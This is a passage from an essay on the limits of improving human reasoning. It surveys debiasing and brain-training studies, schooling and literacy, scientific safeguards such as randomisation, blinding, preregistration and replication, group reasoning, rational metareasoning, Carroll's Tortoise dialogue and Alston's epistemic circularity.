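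The training showed no benefit on other kinds of problem. In one, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are in now (second, though many people say first). In another, four carpenters make four chairs in four hours, and you have to work out how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs (also four hours). Trained people improved no more on these than untrained people did. In the later study, training on the firemen problem did not help with the cashier problem, or the other way round, although in both a stereotype distracts people from a simple fact about probability. Each round had only one or two problems of each unrelated kind, so the experiments could have missed a small benefit.

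Boissin and colleagues point out that nobody learns algebra in five minutes. They think the participants already knew the necessary mathematics from school, and that the explanation showed them it applied to this kind of problem. On this account, the training added little knowledge and no capacity.

The connection might be to the logic of the problem or to its wording. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) raises this question about other fast judgements that appear logical. It argues that teaching people logic should change those judgements if they are responding to logic, but should make little difference if they are matching surface features. Bat-and-ball training is harder to interpret, because it could teach people to respond to the words "more than" as easily as to the underlying equation. Participants also saw problems of the same kind in a row, shortly after an explanation.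 Noticing the same structure in a shop or a contract would be a harder test.

Two months later, the 34 of the 47 people trained on the bat and ball who came back had kept about two-thirds of their gain. Before training, 6 per cent of their first answers were right, compared with 58 per cent just after it and 40 per cent at the retest. The retest had no untrained group, but practice alone had added only about six points in the original experiment. *Boosting debiasing*, a 2024 study of 120 adults, found that repeating the training within a week helped almost everyone, including people who had not benefited from one session.

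In *Can we train better medical intuition?*, Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin (2026) propose similar training for doctors, who often have to decide quickly. The proposal makes sense if a hospital can identify a mistake that its doctors make repeatedly. But doctors would probably need separate training for each kind of mistake, and they aren't told in advance which kind a patient's case is likely to provoke.

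### Exercising general capacities

People would not need training to correct one mistake at a time if they could enlarge the capacities that all reasoning uses. Companies and researchers have tried to do this with "brain training", often using memory exercises that get harder as the player improves. They hope that working memory strengthens with practice like a muscle, so that someone who practises remembering sequences of letters will also reason better.

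In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined the results of 14 meta-analyses of cognitive-training programmes, including working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons and chess. *Cognitive Training*, a later review by Fernand Gobet and Sala, gives the total as 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer). Far transfer, such as better reasoning after memory practice, was negligible, and it disappeared once Sala and colleagues allowed for publication bias and placebo effects, in which people do better because they expect to.

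Sala and colleagues estimated how much the true effects differed between studies, beyond what chance would produce, because an average of zero could hide a few programmes that work well among many that do not. They found very little difference, and so no sign of an especially good programme or of a group of people who benefited more than others.

Newer reviews are less uniform but give little reason for optimism. *Training Willpower* (2022) covers 16 meta-analyses, mostly of children, adolescents and older adults. Ten found near transfer and only four found far transfer. The review counts improvements in schoolwork and ratings of problem behaviour as far transfer, and some raters knew who had been trained. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) pooled trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. Even for near transfer, the average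 effect straight after training was only 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.23 to 0.50.

### What schooling improves

Unlike brain training, school seems to raise intelligence. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, which could inflate the estimate, so the researchers used three kinds of study that reduce this bias.

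The estimated gain was 1.2 points per year of education in studies that compared people who had the same test score earlier in life but different amounts of education afterwards. It was 2.1 points in studies of changes in the law that forced some children to stay in school longer. It was 5.2 points in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, though these tested children while they were young, when a year of lessons may matter most.

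A higher IQ score need not mean a larger general capacity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called g. In a simple model, a person's score on test i is

λᵢg + sᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly that test depends on g, and sᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including skills specific to the test. If schooling raised g, scores would rise on every test in proportion to λᵢ. A test with λ = 0.8 would gain twice as much as one with λ = 0.4. If schooling taught particular skills, the gains could follow any pattern.

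Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared these possibilities in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015). They used data on 1,091 people born in 1936 who took an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11 and ten mental tests at about 70. They adjusted for the scores at 11 and found that the best-fitting model linked education directly to particular tests, with no effect on g.

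This result comes from one cohort, whose members were not randomly assigned to more or less schooling. But it explains how school can raise test scores even though memory exercises do not improve reasoning. Schools spend many years teaching vocabulary, arithmetic and ways of classifying things, and intelligence tests use much of this. Improving many separate skills can make a large difference to a person's life without increasing any capacity those skills share.

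### Learning to read

Reading is the best-studied cultural invention that changes the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal for *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010). Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children.

In people who could read, written words produced a stronger response in a region on the underside of the left hemisphere, often called the visual word form area. Their visual cortex also responded more strongly to some other images, and hearing speech could activate areas involved in spelling. In the word area, better readers had a slightly weaker response to faces, which suggests that words and faces compete for the same cortex. Most of the changes also appeared in people who learned to read as adults.

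These results are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that people's instructions barely alter the brain that receives them. A fluent reader cannot help reading a familiar word when she glances at it, so a method she once followed letter by letter has become part of how she sees. In Yudkowsky's five levels, this is a case of metaknowledge changing the cognitive level.

An extra year of education doesn't always change the brain so visibly. Nicholas Judd and Rogier Kievit (2024) studied the rise in the British school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, comparing the brains of people born just before and just after the cut-off. They found no difference in brain structure decades later. The extra year may still have affected the brain, because a scan of overall structure cannot detect the small changes in connections that store what someone has learned. Nearly everyone in the study could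 also already read.

### Did culture build the machinery?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks reading is typical of distinctively human thought. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she compares what people think to grain and how they think to the mills that grind it. Most researchers accept that culture supplies much of the grain. Heyes argues that it also supplies some of the mills, including imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people believe and want). Children acquire these "gadgets" from other people, much as they learn to read.

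On her account of imitation, for example, babies are not born able to match the sight of a smile with the feeling of smiling. They learn the match because adults copy their expressions, so they see a smile while feeling themselves smile. Research on mindreading gives some support to the idea that culture plays a role. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language that had few signs for mental states. They did worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, and improved after learning more of those signs.

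If Heyes is right, machinery and method are harder to separate than they seem, because people learn from their culture some of the mechanisms they use to learn from it. A child who has learned to imitate can then acquire many other skills by copying. Hatfield borrowed from Geertz the view that human beings need a culture to form their minds. Heyes goes further by proposing specific mechanisms and saying how children acquire them.

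In *Cognitive Instincts Versus Cognitive Gadgets*, Aida Roige and Peter Carruthers (2019) object that Heyes has set up a false choice. She contrasts gadgets with instincts that are fully specified in the genes, but most of her opponents believe in inherited mechanisms for learning about particular things, such as language or other minds. Like a gadget, such a mechanism would need years of experience and would develop differently in different cultures. The Nicaraguan results fit this account as well as they fit hers, since an inherited capacity for mindreading could still depend on conversation to develop.

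Reading cannot settle the dispute either. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading it, so reading shows that culture can build a specialised skill from older parts. But spoken language and mindreading may be much older, which leaves more time for genes to have played a part. Olivier Morin also notes in *Did Social Cognition Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (2019) that literacy did not spread the way Heyes thinks gadgets such as mindreading did, by helping groups that had them do better than groups that did not.

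### The rules of learning

Even Heyes thinks that people inherit a "starter kit", which includes a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general processes for learning, remembering and controlling attention. These processes produce the gadgets in a child who grows up among people who already have them. Her critics think that people inherit more than this.

Both sides can therefore accept Yudkowsky's narrower definition of a constant brain as one whose rules of adaptation stay the same. Experience could have produced both trained intuitions and the visual word form area by changing the connections between neurons under the existing rules. None of the training studies measured those rules directly, but if five minutes of training on the bat-and-ball problem had improved them, people should also have become better at learning other things, and there is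 no evidence that they did.

People can influence how well they learn by spacing out their practice, getting enough sleep or drinking coffee. These choices change the input to the learning process and the conditions it works under. That is different from examining the rule by which a synapse strengthens, writing a better one and testing it. Someone learning to read cannot choose which part of her cortex will respond to words, or decide that learning to read should not change how her cortex responds to faces.

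## Scientific procedures as a correction for individual judgement

A teacher who favours a charming pupil cannot choose to read his essay as if she had never met him. But a colleague can cover the names on the essays before the teacher marks them. She still likes the pupil as much as ever, but she doesn't have to notice her bias, want to resist it or guess how many marks it adds. Unless she recognises his handwriting, she doesn't know which essay is his, so she can't favour him.

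Wilson and Brekke's four steps for correcting a bias all depend on the biased person. Covering the names on students' work takes one step, and someone other than the grader can do it for the whole class. Scientists use several procedures like this, each suited to a different error.

### Randomisation

A doctor testing a new drug may tend to give it to patients who seem strong enough to tolerate it. Suppose the drug has no effect and she has 1,000 patients. 500 are mildly ill, and 80 per cent of them will recover. The other 500 are severely ill, and 40 per cent of them will recover. If she gives the drug to 350 mild and 150 severe cases, 340 of those 500 patients (68 per cent) recover, compared with 260 of the 500 (52 per cent) who go without it. The drug therefore appears to raise the recovery rate by 16 percentage points.

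If she tosses a coin for each patient instead, the expected recovery rate is 60 per cent in both groups. The coin also tends to balance differences she has never thought of, which she could not do by matching patients herself. Luck alone still typically produces a gap in recovery rates of about 3 percentage points with 500 patients in each group, and about 15 with 20 in each.

Early studies of hormone treatment after the menopause found less heart disease among women who took hormones than among those who did not, but the women who took them had chosen to do so and tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, assigned oestrogen and progestin at random and found in 2002 that the women who took them had more heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015)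 cites an economic analysis which estimated that the research returned about $140 for every dollar spent.

Researchers still have to decide whom to recruit, what to compare the treatment with and what to measure. A perfectly randomised trial in middle-aged men may be a poor guide to treating older women.

### Blinding

Even when patients are assigned a drug at random, people's hopes can still affect the results. Patients who know they are taking the drug may feel better because they expect to, and a doctor who believes in it may read a doubtful scan in its favour. If all the pills look identical and neither the patients nor the doctor know which contain the drug, hope affects both groups alike. If it adds b points to every patient's score, the difference between the groups is the same whatever b is, so nobody has to estimate it. The teacher correcting her own marks, by contrast, had to deduct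 between 0 and 2b points to make them more accurate.

In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others judged the same outcomes without knowing. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent.

Blinding doesn't always work, because side effects can reveal who has the real drug, and a surgeon always knows whether she has operated. Even when blinding removes favouritism, it doesn't make anyone better at reading scans.

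### Preregistration

A researcher can run a randomised, blinded trial and still fool herself when interpreting the results. Nosek (2017) gives the example of someone who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved is the most relevant. If the treatment does nothing, and each outcome independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The researcher may be sincere, because once she knows which outcome improved, she can easily think of reasons why it was the obvious one to look at.

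In preregistration, a researcher writes down the main outcome and the analysis in advance and lodges the plan publicly. Hindsight then does no harm to the main test, because she has already committed to the plan. She still has to choose a sensible outcome and analysis, and somebody has to compare the published article with the plan.

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had registered its main outcome before publication, and all of the later ones had.

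| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that reported a benefit fell from 57 to 8 per cent. But twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to pick the outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have counted as successes, not far below the earlier rate.

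Around 2000, ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of its large trials. Kaplan and Irvin think it unlikely that tougher comparisons explain the fall, since in both periods about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo. They also doubt that drug companies had run out of good drugs, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already done well enough to win approval.

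In their list of trials, a change in the main outcomes may explain part of the fall in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or other illness. The change cannot explain the whole fall, because among trials that counted such events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and only 1 of 21 did afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Every later trial had registered in advance and no earlier trial had, so their data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the time.

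Evidence from psychology is a reason for caution. A comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered ones, though they did have larger samples. Perhaps psychologists often wrote plans that were too vague to constrain what they did, or departed from their plans without readers noticing.

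### Registered Reports

Some journals go further and review the plan before the researcher collects any data. In this format, called a Registered Report, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the result, provided the reviewers approve the plan. *Registered Reports* points out that authors then no longer need to hunt for positive and clean results. The format also protects against bias in the reviewers. To counter this kind of bias, Lord and colleagues told people to imagine that a study of capital punishment had come out the other way. Reviewers of a Registered Report don't need to do this when they judge the plan, because there is no result yet.

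Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, a conference talk from 2019, compared 68 Registered Reports with 142 ordinary psychology papers published from 2013 to 2018. She checked whether the first hypothesis in each paper had found support. It had in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 43 per cent of the Registered Reports. (The version she and her colleagues published in 2021 gives 96 and 44 per cent.)

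The higher figure is hard to believe even without the comparison. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists test were true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would succeed only about 80 per cent of the time. Scheel notes that psychology studies are notorious for their low chances of detecting effects. Either many failures were never published, or researchers had found ways to turn them into successes.

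The lower figure has other possible explanations. About two-thirds of the Registered Reports repeated earlier research, while none of the ordinary papers did, and people may choose to repeat findings that they already doubt. Among the 26 Registered Reports of original research, 54 per cent found support for their first hypothesis, so replications explain only part of the gap, although this sample is small. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a negative result, because it guarantees publication, and Scheel could not rule this out.

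### Independent replication

Careful researchers can also get wrong results by chance. *Replication Studies* gives the example of a design with a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that isn't there (b in the earlier formula for checking) and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is (a). Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. They get positive results for 80 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones, so 64 per cent of the positive results are correct. If another team repeats all 125 of these studies with new participants, about 64 true hypotheses and 2 false ones get positive results again, and 97 per cent of these repeated positive results are correct.

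The calculation assumes that the two teams make independent errors. If both use a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing, the second study will repeat the first one's mistake. Someone still has to judge whether the original design made sense and whether the new study tests the same claim. For example, a researcher repeating a 2009 study of American voters that featured President Obama has to decide whether to keep him or substitute the current president.

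*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Weighted by paper, 49 per cent of the findings were statistically significant again in the same direction, 10 per cent were significant in the opposite direction, and 40 per cent showed no clear effect. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen definitions of a successful replication.

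A replication can fail even when the original finding is true, so we can't conclude that half of the findings are false. Journals prefer significant results, so they publish chance overestimates of an effect more often than underestimates. In a discussion paper for the Institute for Replication, Vu points out that a replication may then be large enough to detect the published effect but too small to detect the real one. The median sample in Tyner and colleagues' replications was 545. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size will detect it only about 65 per cent of the time.

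We also can't learn much from these papers about whether preregistration has made published findings more reliable, because most psychologists only began preregistering their studies towards the end of the period. An earlier project matched the original results for 39 per cent of 100 psychology papers, according to The New York Times (2026). However, it selected papers differently, so the higher rate in 2026 is not clear evidence of progress.

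Two honest analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Balazs Aczel and colleagues, took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five people reanalyse the original data independently. Of the reanalyses, 74 per cent supported the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Preregistration would have stopped each analyst from choosing an analysis to fit the result, but they would still have had to judge which analysis to use.

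### Reasoning in groups

Replication takes years, but a colleague can sometimes find the flaw in an argument within a minute. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested the effect of discussion in 1998 with Wason's selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over. About 9 per cent of people working alone solved it, compared with 70 per cent of groups that discussed it.

*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two later studies with the same pattern. One found 9 per cent for people working alone and 50 per cent for groups, and the other, in Japan, found 20 and 63 per cent.

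Voting could not have produced these gains. If five people each have a 9 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right less than 1 per cent of the time. In a discussion, one person with a good argument can persuade four who are wrong. But only 38 per cent of such groups would include someone who started with the right answer, so persuasion alone doesn't easily explain a success rate of 70 per cent. In some groups, people probably combined partial insights into an answer that none of them had at the start. In the Japanese study, persuasion could have been enough, since 67 per cent of groups of five would have included someone who started with the right answer.

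Group members can learn from each other even when they compete. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007), Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. They also did better on new reasoning problems afterwards. The researchers credit this to pooled information and to the money people won or lost, from which they could tell whether they had been right.

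The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a more general explanation in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They think people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. A person making her own case looks for support and stops at the first argument that seems good enough, since her listeners will tell her if it isn't. She is much more demanding with other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one could harm her. On this account, people make mistakes when they reason alone because nobody is there to object to their weak arguments.

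Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested part of this in 2016. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and give their arguments, then showed them some of those arguments as someone else's. More than half of the people who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it supported a wrong answer. The same person with the same knowledge can therefore be a better critic when she thinks the argument isn't hers. The result supports the claim about how people judge arguments, but it doesn't establish why they evolved to judge them that way.

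### When groups do worse

Groups do best when someone can demonstrate the right answer. In the selection task, for example, a person who sees why the 7 card matters can show the others. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way which of two paintings is better.

Even on logical problems, discussion can make matters worse if everyone is inclined to make the same mistake. Massolo and colleagues gave Argentinian students arguments like this one:

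No writer is an actress, but some famous women are, so some writers are not famous women.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. If every writer were a famous woman who did not act, both premises could still be true and the conclusion would be false. Individuals judged this kind of argument correctly 61 per cent of the time and groups only 50 per cent, although groups did better on valid arguments (81 per cent, against 68 for individuals). The researchers suggest that people who believe a conclusion look for a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, and that a group finds one sooner and then wrongly calls the argument valid.

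The result needs to be replicated. Massolo and colleagues counted the 120 people in groups as 120 separate results, though each group of three to five gave a single agreed answer. This makes the differences look more certain than they are. In their second study, groups again did slightly worse on these arguments, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Groups also lose their advantage when people keep their doubts to themselves. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing several others, who were working for him, give an obviously wrong answer. People went along with it about a third of the time, but far less often when even one of the others disagreed. When people copy each other's answers, the group sounds unanimous but is no more accurate. In a review of research on argument in groups, Moshman stresses respect both for reasons and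 for the people who offer them.

### Whose reasoning improves?

One could object that these procedures improve a community's conclusions without improving anyone's thinking. A researcher who works under blinding is as prone to favouritism as before, and may still judge her neighbours unfairly. Scientific procedures clearly help people give better answers on the tasks they were designed for, but there is much less reason to think that following them makes someone a better reasoner elsewhere.

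Discussion may also improve individual reasoning a little. After working in groups, Massolo and colleagues' students did better alone than before on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, although practice could explain this. The students in the auctions also applied some of what they had learned to new problems. Some philosophers regard private reasoning as a form of argument that people first learn with others. If they are right, a person who checks her own case by imagining a critic is using a social procedure.

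The better reply is that reasoning need not take place in one head. Nobody thinks calculating a fifty-digit product is defective reasoning because the person doing it needed paper. A hospital that wants to know whether a drug works needs a trial that gives the right answer, and the private biases of the doctors who ran it matter only if they affect that answer. But a community's majority can hold contradictory beliefs even when each member is consistent, as Dietrich and List showed with their example of climate experts, and there may be no one whose job is to notice. The reply also doesn't help someone who has to decide by tomorrow whether to leave her job.

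In a 2008 essay, *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, Yudkowsky argued that the rules of science protect it from scientists who reason badly. A scientist may believe a theory for foolish reasons, but she must test it by experiment instead of asking others to trust her judgement. Yudkowsky sees this requirement as a limitation as well as a strength, because someone who has correctly worked out from the existing evidence that a theory is true must also wait for an experiment. In other essays he argued that a careful Bayesian could sometimes reach the right conclusion years earlier.

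The delay can be long. For the 25 later heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list, the median time from first funding to publication was eight years, and three took 14. But those trials also show the risk of not waiting for results. Nearly all tested treatments that had looked promising enough to justify a large trial, and only two found a benefit on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for someone with an unusually good record of being right early than for experts in general, and without experiments it is hard to know who has such a record.

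Researchers also have to decide what to test before any of these procedures can help, and they can test only a few ideas because trials are so slow and expensive. In the earlier calculation, where one in ten hypotheses was true, 64 per cent of positive results were correct before replication. If researchers chose less well and only one in a hundred were true, the same design would give 8 correct positive results and about 50 false ones for every 1,000 hypotheses, so only 14 per cent of positive results would be correct.

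## The costs and circularity of reflecting on one's own reasoning

Researchers have to choose which ideas to test because trials take years and cost money. Thinking takes time and effort too, though usually less. Someone who spends an hour comparing two brands of salt gains very little from it. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good applied decision theory to the problem of when further thinking is worthwhile, and in 1991 two AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, set out a theory of "rational metareasoning", or reasoning about how to reason. In their theory, the value of a computation is how much it can be expected to improve the final choice, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses.

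### What a little more thought is worth

Suppose that option A is worth 10 and option B is worth either 0 or 16, with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so someone who has to choose now should take A. If she first finds out what B is worth, she will take B half the time and get 16, and take A the other half and get 10. Her expected result is

0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13

Finding out improves her expected result from 10 to 13, so it pays if it costs less than 3.

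A rough estimate is worth less. If her estimate of B is right 80 per cent of the time, B is worth 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 on average when the estimate is favourable, so she takes it. Her overall expected result is 11.4, a gain of 1.4. But if the estimate is right only 60 per cent of the time, B is worth 9.6 on average even when the estimate is favourable. She will take A either way, so making the estimate gains her nothing. In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, Liu (1999) lists these two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than their benefit justifies, and those that cannot change the decision.

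A computation that helps only in combination with others is harder to value. Say B now has two halves, each worth 0 or 6 with equal chance, and she can look at one half at a time. If the first half is worth 6, B is worth 9 on average, which is still less than A's 10. One look cannot change her choice, so on its own it seems worthless. But a quarter of the time both halves are worth 6, and B is worth 2 more than A. Looking at both halves thus gains her 0.5 on average. If each look reduces her result by 0.2, and she skips the second when the first half is worth 0, she loses 0.3 on average to looking and still comes out 0.2 ahead.

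Russell and Wefald allow for this by defining the value of a computation as what one gains by doing it "and continuing optimally", as *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains. Calculating that value requires working out which computations would follow each possible result. Ten facts with four possible values each already give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations of what a person might know and not know. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), the exact value is generally intractable, and a common approximation values each computation as if one would stop thinking right after it. Someone who used this approximation on the two halves of B would never take the first look.

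### Thinking about whether to think

Calculating the exact value takes effort, even when the calculation is easy. In the first example, suppose that finding out about B costs 2.5. She should do it, since it raises her average payoff from 10 to 13. But if working this out costs her another 1, she ends up with 13 − 2.5 − 1 = 9.5 on average. She would have got 10 by taking A straight away, and an average of 10.5 by finding out about B without first calculating whether to.

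She could try to avoid this by first asking whether the calculation is worth doing. But answering that question also takes effort, as does deciding whether to ask it. If she always had to decide whether a question was worth asking before she asked it, she would never start. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that, for a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because it reaches the same solution with more computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either extreme.

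A student with an hour to do exercises illustrates why. Without planning, she does one a minute, and each minute she spends planning raises her speed by 0.05 exercises a minute. If she plans for p minutes, she finishes

(1 + 0.05p)(60 − p)

exercises. With no planning she finishes 60, with 20 minutes of planning she finishes 80, and with 50 minutes she finishes only 35. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) analyses this kind of division between planning a solution and carrying it out. Of course, a real student does not know the formula, and if she spent half the hour working it out she would have done better to guess.

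In practice, people stop the regress with rules of thumb, such as "compare prices for a car but not for salt", so they don't calculate the value of thinking each time. If someone spends an hour working out a rule that saves her 30 seconds per decision, she recovers the hour after 120 decisions. She can save more time if someone else works out the rule for her.

### Planning strategies found by computer

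In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) had a computer do the demanding work of finding a good planning strategy. In their game, a player moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge, gaining or losing money at each step. The amounts are hidden, but before moving, the player can reveal any of them for $1 each. The player is equally likely to gain or lose at each step, and the amount is $2 or $4 at the first step, $4 or $8 at the second and $24 or $48 at the last.

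A simple case with two separate paths shows where a player should look. Each path has an average payoff of $0. If she reveals the final amount on one path, half the time it will be a gain, averaging $36, and she will take that path. Otherwise, she will take the other. Revealing the final amount therefore raises her expected result by $18. The same calculation gives $3 for looking at the second step and $1.50 for looking at the first.

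The researchers' program solved the game by working out the value of each click given everything a player might know at that point. The best strategy is to look at the ends of the paths first and, if one holds $48, go there at once without checking what lies on the way.

To teach this strategy, the researchers gave some players feedback on their clicks. After a poor click, the player had to wait, and the program highlighted better clicks. Other players got feedback only on their moves, such as "You should have gone left", or no feedback at all. Everyone then took a test without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing paths at random, and 100 is the best possible score or an approximation of it.

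| Test | Feedback on clicks | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Different web, trained and tested on it | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first test, players who had received feedback on their clicks started from the end of a path 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for the others. This difference accounted for all of their advantage. They did not have to think harder or learn any decision theory, and players trained on moves did no better than those who had only practised. Players seem to have needed both the wait and the highlighted clicks, since in a further experiment those who got only one did not do significantly better than those with no feedback.

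The road trip was the hardest test of transfer. People had to plan a cheap journey by looking up hotel prices, and the trip had to end in a city with an airport, where prices varied most. They should have checked the airport hotels first, but even people trained with feedback on their clicks did so only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those given feedback on their moves or no feedback. The difference was statistically significant only against the group without feedback. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in ordinary life, because people can guess that two tasks in the same online experiment are related.

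People also kept using the strategy in a new environment where it had no particular advantage, which suggests they had learned a routine without learning why it worked. The program could find the strategy only because the researchers had given it the range of every reward and the price of every look. Someone choosing a career rarely has such information. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the approach to problems where people can observe only part of the situation, but somebody still has to describe the problem to the computer.

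A rule of thumb saves its user from examining it each time. With unlimited time, could she check that everything she relies on is sound?

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue in 1895 that bears on this question. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two steps from a proof in Euclid and the conclusion that follows from them:

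(A) If two lengths both match a third, they match one another.

(B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.

(Z) Those two sides match one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to accept another statement:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, as long as Achilles writes it down. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts the three premises must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D but not Z, and asks for E. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

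Achilles' mistake was to add C. Anyone who reasons normally can go straight from A and B to Z without it. C doesn't help anyone who cannot, because using it to reach Z takes the same kind of step that the Tortoise refused to take. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something", not just learning that certain statements are true. Similarly, a universal machine can follow the program on its tape only because its own table of rules, which is not on the tape, makes it do so.

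Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though philosophers now consider it a classic. The dialogue is a strong argument that no list of written rules can replace the ability to reason, but it does not help anyone tell good reasoning from bad. Suppose a man always reasons from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is wet" to "it rained", forgetting that someone may have watered the lawn. He doesn't need a written rule to make this inference either, and if he wrote one down, he could accept it as easily as Achilles accepts C. Since everyone has to start by reasoning in some way, how could anyone show that their way is reliable?

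### Using one's eyes to check one's eyes

In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) considers how we might show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose you look out of the window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. I could check by looking too, or we could set up a camera, but then somebody would have to look at the photographs. We might argue that perception must be reliable because it helps us make successful predictions, but we have to look to find out whether the predictions came true.

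Suppose we check many perceptual beliefs, find that 97 per cent are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. We haven't included that conclusion in the evidence, which would make the argument logically circular and therefore useless. But we have trusted perception in collecting the evidence, and Alston calls this "epistemic circularity". He thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and both inductive and deductive reasoning have the same problem.

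Alston nevertheless argues that an argument of this kind can justify its conclusion. Suppose someone who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to doubt her eyes, is justified in believing that a tree is there. She does not have to show first that her eyes are reliable, because then she would also have to show that her way of showing this was reliable, and so on. If at some point we allow her to rely on a process without defending it first, we may as well allow it at the start. She can then collect many justified beliefs about trees and goldfinches and conclude from them that her eyes are reliable.

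On this account, people can be justified in a belief without being able to justify it to a critic. The circular argument will not persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they will doubt the evidence too. People also can't finish justifying all their beliefs, because each argument relies on something else, and if they insist on defending that as well, they soon have to assume what they set out to prove. Alston compares this with tying things down. We can tie down any one belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also tie down every rope we use.

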